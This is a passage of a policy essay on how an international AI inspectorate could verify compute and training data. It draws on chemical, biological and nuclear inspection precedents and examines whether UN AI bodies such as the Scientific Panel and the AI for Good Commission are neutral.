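Under managed access, the host can limit what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still do their job. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules let a company put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. Inspectors may also choose a share of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. These rules were written for the most intrusive inspections but can also be used at some ordinary ones.

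The OPCW built the same idea into its instruments. When inspectors test a sample on site, they can run the software in a "blinded" mode, which compares the result with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. If a company is developing a new fungicide, the inspector learns only that it is not a nerve agent.

A confidentiality annex covers the information inspectors take away. The OPCW classifies it by sensitivity, staff sign secrecy agreements that continue after they leave the organization, and a commission can settle disputes over breaches. A state can also reject particular inspectors in advance. However, the OPCW is not liable if a staff member leaks a secret, so the company would have to pursue the individual.

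No leak of a company's trade secrets from these inspections is publicly known, and the commission has had no disputes to settle. But the OPCW has had other security problems. In 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked near its headquarters with equipment to break into its wireless network. In 2020, investigators found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality about an inquiry into a chemical attack in Syria. Both cases concerned information of political value. A frontier model's weights would have both political and commercial value, so an AI inspectorate should expect more attacks than there have been on the chemical industry's files.

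States have also been unwilling to use the convention's strongest power, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. No state has done so in almost 30 years, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Routine inspections therefore show that inspectors can visit declared plants without harming their owners, but they give much less reason to think that inspectors would find a hidden plant.

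American chemical manufacturers supported the convention and were willing to be inspected, partly because they expected to lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Members would restrict trade with non-members. The manufacturers had also helped to negotiate the rules and taken part in trial inspections. Congress added further protections. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, and the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security.

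### Why biology got no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, but that July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk".

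American drug companies had lobbied hard on the second point. Unlike a chemical sample, a microbe multiplies, so a visitor who left with a few cells of a production strain could take the means of making the product. After running a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant in 1993, British officials thought that managed access could protect commercial secrets, but the companies were not reassured.

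The protocol collapsed only partly because of industry's secrets. The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence research, some of which the *New York Times* revealed that September. And Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A laboratory can use the same equipment to grow a dangerous organism for a vaccine or a weapon, and can destroy the evidence within hours.

The negotiators tried to satisfy the worried governments by letting hosts decide much of what visitors would see. Each concession made it easier to argue that the visits would find nothing. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if companies first demand that inspectors see less and then complain that the inspections are useless.

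At the end of 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, preferably by the end of 2025. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors and no protocol to create them. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

### Compute looks like chemistry, data like biology

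Whether inspectors can protect a secret depends largely on whether it is separate from what they need to know.

| Subject of the inspection | What the inspector needs to know | What the owner wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Whether a banned chemical is present | Production methods, customers, new products |
| Biological laboratory | What the staff are growing, and why | Production strains, research plans |
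| Compute | How large a training run was | Weights, training methods, business plans |
| Training data | What the model learned from | Largely the same thing |

Inspecting compute resembles inspecting chemical plants. The inspector needs to count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used, and can do both without reading the model's weights. An instrument could work like the OPCW's blinded software and report only whether a run had passed 10^26 FLOP. Data centres, like chemical plants, are large and fixed, so a company cannot quickly dispose of one before an inspection.

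Training data are more like biological materials. Someone can copy the data in full and carry the copy out of the building, a small amount can matter, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker can use the same virology papers. An inspector who has to confirm what data a model was trained on will also learn a good deal about how it was made, which is close to what the company wants to keep secret.

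The comparison is weaker for narrow questions about data. An inspector can check whether a collection contains any of 10,000 listed papers without seeing the proportions of code and novels. A body that asked only such questions could keep most of the recipe secret, but it would need to see much more of the recipe to judge whether a whole data set was fair to the world's languages.

Judging by both treaties, companies' attitudes to inspection depend on incentives as well as on secrets. Chemical manufacturers stood to lose exports if their country stayed out, while drug companies faced no such loss. AI developers don't face one today either, but they would if the countries in an agreement closed their markets to uninspected models.

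### Checking without taking copies

The simplest protection is a secure room. The company puts its data on a computer without an internet connection, and inspectors search it there and leave with notes but no copies. American courts have used similar arrangements for OpenAI's training data in copyright cases.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could search the data. The experts spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024. Then OpenAI's engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that the engineers recovered most of the files, but without the folder structure and names that made them usable, so the experts had to repeat about a week's work. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

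The episode suggests that outsiders can examine a frontier developer's data under a court's protection, even when they are suing the developer. It also shows the weakness of doing so on the company's own machines. An international inspector would need a computer that neither side could alter alone, and would probably not have a judge nearby to hear complaints.

Remote computation lets inspectors analyze a company's data without seeing it. They write a question as a small program and test it on invented data. The company reads the program, runs it on the real data, and returns only the answer. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with outside researchers who studied the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The researchers received statistics about what the systems recommended to users, but not the users' records.

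Answering an inspector's questions can reveal secrets. Fifty questions such as what share of the data is computer code, and what share is Python, would reveal much of a company's mix of training data. The two sides could limit the number of questions or allow only yes-or-no answers. The inspector could then find out whether medical records make up more than 0.1% of the data, for example, without learning the exact share.

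Inspectors sometimes have secrets to protect too. A list of the most dangerous biology papers would be useful to an attacker, so a biosecurity agency may not want to give it to every developer. With a method called private set intersection, each side scrambles its list so that the other cannot read it, and software finds only the entries that appear on both. This method easily finds exact matches, but it would miss a translation or paraphrase of the same paper.

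A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into, can also keep both sides' material private. In a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, OpenMined used an enclave to test GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret model. The evaluator did not see the weights, and the model's owner did not see the test questions. The pilot showed that the arrangement works, but GPT-2 is tiny and already public, so no one's secrets were at risk. The pilot also tested a finished model, which is easier than searching trillions of tokens of training data.

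These methods protect the company's secrets, but they do not guarantee that the company has supplied the right material. From 2010, for example, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined the source code of its network equipment to address the British government's security concerns. But in 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

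An AI inspector in a secure room would have the same difficulty if the company had recorded no hashes during training and then loaded a cleaned copy of its training data.

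## How far the comparison with nuclear safeguards holds

Nuclear inspectors have long had the same difficulty, because a government can show them one building while it enriches uranium in another. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body that reports to the UN. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI far more capable than people, and a few weeks later Guterres said he favoured the idea. He has since been less specific. In November 2026 he told the Security Council that people trusted aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers were held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That is an argument for regulating companies, which the IAEA does not do.

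The comparison with nuclear safeguards works fairly well for chips but poorly for training data. Even for chips, it is less encouraging than it seems, because the most powerful countries exempted their own nuclear weapons from inspection.

### From international ownership to inspection

Getting the material is the hardest part of building a nuclear bomb. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for a bomb. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in the fuel of a running reactor and can then be separated at a chemical plant.

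In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department published a plan to control nuclear materials. Advisers chaired by David Lilienthal wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, rather than rely on inspecting national plants. The same plant could produce material for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge a government's intentions. Under the plan, a government caught with its own enrichment plant would have broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

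Lilienthal's advisers also doubted that good scientists would want a job that was only policing other people, so they planned for the authority to do research as well. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble recruiting, and would have to compete with the salaries at OpenAI and Google.

President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

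The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. Under the American plan, an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority would have owned part of Soviet industry and surveyed Soviet territory, while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet leadership also wanted its own bomb, and its scientists tested one in August 1949. Ten of the 12 members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. China could make much the same complaint today about a treaty that opened its data centres to inspectors while American companies kept their lead.

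President Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain in December 1953. A new agency would help countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and countries that accepted the help would let inspectors check that they were not using it for weapons. That agency, the IAEA, came into being in July 1957. It owned no mines, and it could apply safeguards (declarations, measurements and inspections) only where governments had agreed to them.

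The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, greatly expanded inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty let five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five countries choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

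The inspectorate therefore came 11 years after the first plan, and the duty to accept full inspection came 24 years after it. One country had the bomb in 1946, three had it by 1957, and at least five had it by 1970, when they held about 38,000 warheads between them. The rivals mostly agreed on inspecting other countries, so the IAEA is weak evidence that rivals will agree to be inspected themselves, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

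An AI treaty on those terms would send inspectors to Kenya and Germany but not to the United States or China, which have most of the computing power. The exemption made some sense for nuclear weapons, because each additional nuclear-armed country was a danger in itself, but it makes much less sense for AI if the danger comes from the largest training runs.

### How safeguards work

A government starts by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. It must keep accounts of the material even if a private company owns the plant. The inspectors then check a simple balance:

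material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 546 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). The amounts allow for losses during manufacture. Some critics consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and bomb designs have improved since.

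Some material sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact, so a gap of 4 kg between a plant's records and its measured stock does not prove theft. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras that record storage areas between visits. If a seal is intact, they usually don't have to measure the contents again.

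How often the IAEA inspects nuclear material depends on how quickly a country could turn it into a bomb. The agency aims to notice within about a month if a significant quantity of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium goes missing. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

In recent years, the International Atomic Energy Agency has made about 3,000 inspections and other verification visits annually, covering more than 1,300 sites. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that pays for verification. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was about three times the agency's regular annual budget, so money need not be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate.

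If the inspectors cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement and must report any breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Each of the Council's five permanent members, the same five countries whose weapons the treaty exempts, can veto those sanctions, a problem Baruch foresaw in 1946.

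### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq passed its routine inspections throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site that routine inspectors had been visiting for years. Those inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and had little practical means of looking in neighbouring buildings.

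Governments took six years to agree on a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 countries have it in force. In an AI agreement, a chip register would help inspectors look for undeclared data centres, much as declarations about centrifuge factories help them look for undeclared enrichment plants.

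The inspectors' measurements worked very well in North Korea, giving other governments more than a decade's warning before the country tested a bomb in 2006. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times and therefore probably had more. When the agency asked in 1993 to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactors but later collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003.

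Iran's case is still open. An opposition group revealed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In a 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accepted closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, who spoke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. In significant quantities, that is

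440 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

Grossi put it at roughly a dozen warheads' worth, though he stressed that Iran did not have a bomb.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites that month and were at war with Iran again in 2026. In April, Grossi said inspectors had not been able to return to the bombed sites. In June, Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that he was confident inspections would take place. In September, he told the agency's annual conference that he had been forced to withdraw his inspectors. They had made no checks on the ground for more than six months, apart from one at the Bushehr power station in June, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Governments asked to declare their largest data centres may conclude from this that a list of sites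 for inspectors could also serve as a list of targets.

The Security Council has also become less useful. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, pointed out to Grossi in April that the Council had passed no new sanctions resolution since 2017. Grossi replied that the great powers used to agree on Iran and North Korea despite their other quarrels, but that this consensus had gone, perhaps for a long time. He expected the Council to decide case by case.

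Diplomats found one way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a party could start a process that would restore earlier UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, for instance by stopping chip exports to a violator unless members voted to resume them. This would work only if the countries that export the chips complied.

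Safeguards have also had successes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. Military alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain much of the difference. South Africa is a clearer success for the inspectors. It dismantled its six bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and opened its sites and production records. Inspectors compared years of operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. An AI developer that kept a full training record and was willing to share it could clear itself in a similar way.

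### Chips compared with nuclear material

In 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI because safeguards depend on material that inspectors can trace and measure, and AI has no good equivalent. Ian Stewart, a specialist in non-proliferation, raised similar doubts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, because advanced work may be secret, the technology has so many users, and people can build it into so many systems.

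These are good objections to counting AI models but much weaker objections to counting chips. The table compares nuclear material with chips and training data on six points.

| | Nuclear material | Chips | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes, once enriched or separated | Yes, with few manufacturers | Mostly no |
| Measurable threshold | Kilograms, based on physics | FLOP, but the right limit changes | None agreed |
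| Private developers | Governments answer for them | Governments could answer for them | Companies hold most of the records |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months to a few years | From one training run to the next |
| Civilian value | High, but little above 20% enrichment | Very high at every scale | Very high |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible, but model weights copy easily | Easy |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Many countries have uranium deposits, whereas one company makes most of the leading AI chips. A chip that inspectors lose track of will probably be broken or badly out of date within ten years, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

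Inspectors could also visit often enough to see a training run in progress. The example run described earlier would take 65 days, so an inspector who came every month would arrive at least twice. The speed of construction is a bigger problem. An enrichment plant usually takes years to build, but xAI said in 2024 that it had put together a cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days.

The threshold is where chips compare worst. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did when the treaty came into force. If the amount had halved every eight months, like the compute in Epoch AI's estimate, then after ten years the threshold of 8 kg would have had to fall to

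8,000 g ÷ 2^15 ≈ 0.24 g.

Nuclear material accounting could not detect a quarter of a gram in a plant that handles tonnes. An AI agency would need the power to keep revising its threshold, which the IAEA has never needed.

Uranium can also give inspectors a warning sign that chips cannot. Power stations do not need uranium enriched to 60%, so finding it is evidence that a government has plans beyond generating electricity. The closest equivalent to an enrichment level in AI is the size of a training run, but a company also needs a large run to build a better office assistant.

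Private ownership of AI matters less than people sometimes suggest. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which then have to get the necessary records and access from companies, and an AI agency could do the same. But governments built most of the early nuclear plants and knew them well, while officials today learn much of what they know about frontier models from the developers.

The most serious difference arises after training. Each new bomb needs another few kilograms of nuclear material, so catching a second theft is useful even if inspectors missed the first. A company or government that completes one secret training run can copy the weights onto every suitable computer it owns, so an inspectorate that counts chips would have to catch the first run.

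Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six layers of verification, compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as the checks used successfully in nuclear arms control. He argued that researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and that governments should set up an incomplete inspection system early and give it the means to expand quickly.

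The case of Iraq supports that second piece of advice. When the country's secret nuclear programme came to light, the IAEA already had trained inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most governments, so it needed new powers but not a new organisation. Baker's conclusion still depends on preparations that have barely begun and on governments wanting verification.

### Training data compared with nuclear material

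The accounting equation works because a kilogram of plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer there. It also works for chips. If a data centre starts with 16,000 chips, receives 4,000 and ships 1,000, inspectors should find 19,000.

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by checking a site's stock against its records, but copying data leaves the original stock unchanged. A developer with 60 terabytes of training data can send a copy to another developer abroad and still have 60 terabytes, so its accounts balance. A hash can serve as a kind of seal, but a matching hash does not show that nobody has copied the files.

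No one has defined a significant quantity of data either. Plutonium from different reactors varies in quality, but 8 kg is a sensible warning level for nearly all of it. With data, a short laboratory protocol might be dangerous even though a million words of recipes are not. The amount that matters also depends on what else a model has learned and how skilled its user is.

Training data have more in common with the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which safeguards do not cover, than with nuclear material. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within three years. Governments can still keep particular designs secret, but the nuclear order has lasted because it depends on the difficulty of getting the material rather than on everyone remaining ignorant of the physics.

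An AI agreement could follow the same logic by concentrating on chips and accepting that most text will circulate. Unpublished data on dangerous pathogens are an exception. Biosecurity researchers have proposed graded access to such data, but this looks more like the protection of weapons designs than like an IAEA inspection.

Nuclear safeguards also offer no guidance on how to pay novelists whose books are used to train AI, or how to protect patients' privacy. The IAEA keeps track of uranium, but it does not decide what a mining company owes Niger or the villages near a mine. The biodiversity fund is more useful to study for people who want a fair return for training data, because its parties at least negotiated over money.

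### What inspected countries would get in return

Countries accepted safeguards partly because they got something in return. The IAEA still helps its members with radiotherapy, drought-resistant crops and pest control, as well as nuclear power. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager used game theory to argue that the leaders in a dangerous technology can sometimes prevent a race by sharing knowledge with countries that agree not to pursue its most dangerous uses. A country that can get the benefits without racing has less reason to take risks to catch up.

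The leaders in AI could offer other countries computing time, chips or access to models. Barbados and Kenya might well accept inspection in return. The United States would gain little because it already has all three, and the offer would tempt China mainly if it included the chips that the United States now withholds. American officials would then have to give their main rival better hardware in exchange for a promise, which is harder than giving a small country a research reactor.

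Helping countries use a technology peacefully can also help them misuse it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both peacefully. An AI body could reduce that risk by providing computing time in data centres it can monitor, rather than model weights that countries can download. It could cut off the computing time if a country broke its promise, but it could not take back the weights.

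The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent for Washington and Beijing. Under a 1987 agreement, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases to confirm it. Neither side needed development aid, because each gave up its own missiles to get rid of the other's. The inspectors worked for the two governments, not the IAEA, so the precedent supports inspections between rivals much more than it supports a UN agency.

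### What Grossi and a rival candidate want

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not want the agency's model extended to the whole of AI. In an interview published on 7 July 2026, he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom.

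Rosatom is a Russian state corporation, so a promise from it is close to a promise from the government, unlike one from a private company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Grossi's comparison does not address who would hold a private company to its guarantee.

The Saudi newspaper Al-Watan reported the same views on 13 July. It named no source for them and may have relied on the RIA interview, so it adds little independent confirmation. What Grossi has said elsewhere is consistent with them, though. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* quotes him as calling AI "in and by itself neutral" and complains that he has offered relatively little on how to govern it. (Its writer runs a company that sells AI tools to diplomats and thinks the UN should worry more about using AI than about regulating it.)

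Grossi is also a candidate to succeed Guterres, and decided to keep his IAEA post during the campaign, as PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto him, and two of them, the United States and Russia, want national governments to keep control of AI. He therefore has a reason to avoid proposing a powerful new agency, whatever he thinks of its merits. If he was trying to win over the permanent members, he has not succeeded so far. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, eight of the 15 members discouraged his candidacy, including three permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

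His experience is still relevant, and it does not rule out a narrow agency. In April he said that international organisations work very well when they have a clear mandate and provide a service that countries cannot provide alone, citing civil aviation and shipping. He called AI "a bigger debate than that". An agency that only registered chips and checked reports of large training runs would have the sort of mandate he praised. His objection would apply to an agency that oversaw AI in general, including all its training data.

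Ivonne A-Baki, Tonga's nominee to lead the United Nations, called in September 2026 for governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. She is an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and a former trade minister of Ecuador. She told the news agency AFP that AI would make a third world war even more dangerous, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She also said that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future, and that Trump and Xi should cooperate instead of competing.

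Taken literally, her request would achieve less than she probably intends, because no international agency inspects the nuclear weapons of the nine countries that have them. Her point about the two leading powers has more historical support. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments then bargained over the text. Each superpower already had thousands of warheads, and the drafts did not require either country to let inspectors see them.

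## Would an international body be neutral?

Governments of countries without frontier AI developers fear that an AI treaty would exempt the leading powers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, so many of them want a neutral body to run it. People mean different things by "neutral". Some mean that every member has an equal say. Others mean that politics does not change the body's findings, or that the people who make a decision have nothing to gain from it.

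An international body can give every government an equal say and still let politics shape its findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), delegates from member governments approve the summary of every report line by line, and any of them can object. In Berlin in April 2014, they used this power to remove several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would count against them in climate negotiations. The scientists' full report kept the figures, but few politicians read the full reports.

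Excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier training best, because they work for the companies that do it. Finding members without a stake is easier for compute than for data. A government can probably find a competent person to count chips who owns no shares in a chip company, but almost everyone has a stake in training data, whether as a writer, a patient or a speaker of a neglected language. A committee that sets payments for data therefore has to include people with a stake, though it can balance their interests.

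### How states chose the Scientific Panel

A public body is captured when a state, company or funder steers it to serve their own interests. States had two chances to steer the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, first when they nominated candidates and again when they voted.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked one list of 40, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for the vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN summary of the meeting. Inquirer reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

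Ukraine's representative objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions. The only Russian on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that trains its own language models. Since the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject the nominee without rejecting the other 39 experts. The same procedure protected those experts, because no government could remove just one whose views it disliked.

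Four other members work mainly for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries when UN members designed the Panel, doubts that it can keep out such companies' influence. The Panel can have up to two members from the same employer, so 20 companies could in principle fill all the seats.

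Negotiators agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but they disagreed about whether it should be independent of governments. Oweke says developing countries wanted states to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Both sides could call their position neutral, since the poorer countries wanted an equal say and the richer ones wanted findings free of politics.

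The rules on conflicts of interest became mandatory but less specific during the negotiations. A draft the United Nations (2025) circulated in June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. By mid-July, a later United Nations draft required disclosure of "all conflicts of interest" and no longer mentioned potential or perceived ones. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires members to keep their disclosures up to date but does not require anyone to publish them.

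### The dispute over the first report

A week after the Panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests. It warns that developers assess the safety of their own models, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. It also gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research of some of the Panel's best-known members.

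Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. They and their publisher disclosed interests of their own beneath the article. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended the Panel, and the website that published the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The UN has an answer to part of this. Its *FAQ* page states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", so governments cannot remove a figure as they did in Berlin. At the launch on 1 July, Bengio told reporters that the Panel leaves recommendations to governments because making them would politicise its work and "pollute" its evidence, according to the UN transcript. He said the design was meant to avoid the political wrangling that occurred over the IPCC's summary.

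That separation protects facts from bias better than it protects the choice of which facts to collect. A panel can report without bias how computing power is divided among countries. But whether its next brief covers chips, biological risk or payment for training data depends on what its members think matters, and the Panel has not published a method for choosing.

The reply on disagreement is also incomplete. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states in its disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points a Sberbank manager, a Meta researcher or any other member rejected.

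Staffing is another weak point. According to Oweke, governments did not want to put the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. As a partial safeguard, three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the substance of its texts.

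In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". One such tie has been public for some time. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is also a donor to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads. It is hard to say which way this would push Bengio, who has asked governments to license frontier AI. Readers can judge such ties only if they know about them, which is a good reason to publish members' interests.

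### Companies in the AI for Good Commission

Companies have a more visible place in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce head Marc Benioff. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) lists Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among the members, along with the heads of Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere. Google and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE also have seats, but the American and Chinese governments do not.

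The Commission cannot make rules. Its members meet once a year and issue what ITU's *About the Commission* calls "clear calls to action". But one of its three themes is the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" in AI, and ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* also includes the effects of concentrated compute and data. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn a great deal from that concentration. Their executives know the subject well, but they are poorly placed to judge whether governments should address it.

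In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts object to the apparent lack of meaningful civil society and academic representation on the Commission, and ask how it relates to the UN's other AI bodies. One signatory, the children's rights researcher Sonia Livingstone, also sits on the Scientific Panel. The ITU says more commissioners will join and bring a wider range of views.

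The Commission is fairly harmless as a discussion group. The ITU modelled it on a 2010 broadband commission, and after 15 years of that group's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A body with the same membership and the power to set reporting thresholds would be a much more serious problem.

Companies probably have more influence over technical standards, which few outsiders follow. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms about international product standards and found that European firms often did better than American ones because their national standards bodies were better organised and informed them earlier. Money mattered, but so did presenting a common position early. In 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory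 reported that 55% of the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act came from companies and consultancies, and 9% from civil society. This doesn't prove that companies got the text they wanted.

Governments can organise too. At the ITU, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads work on a testing system built on a 2025 standard for evaluating large models. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, told the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it".

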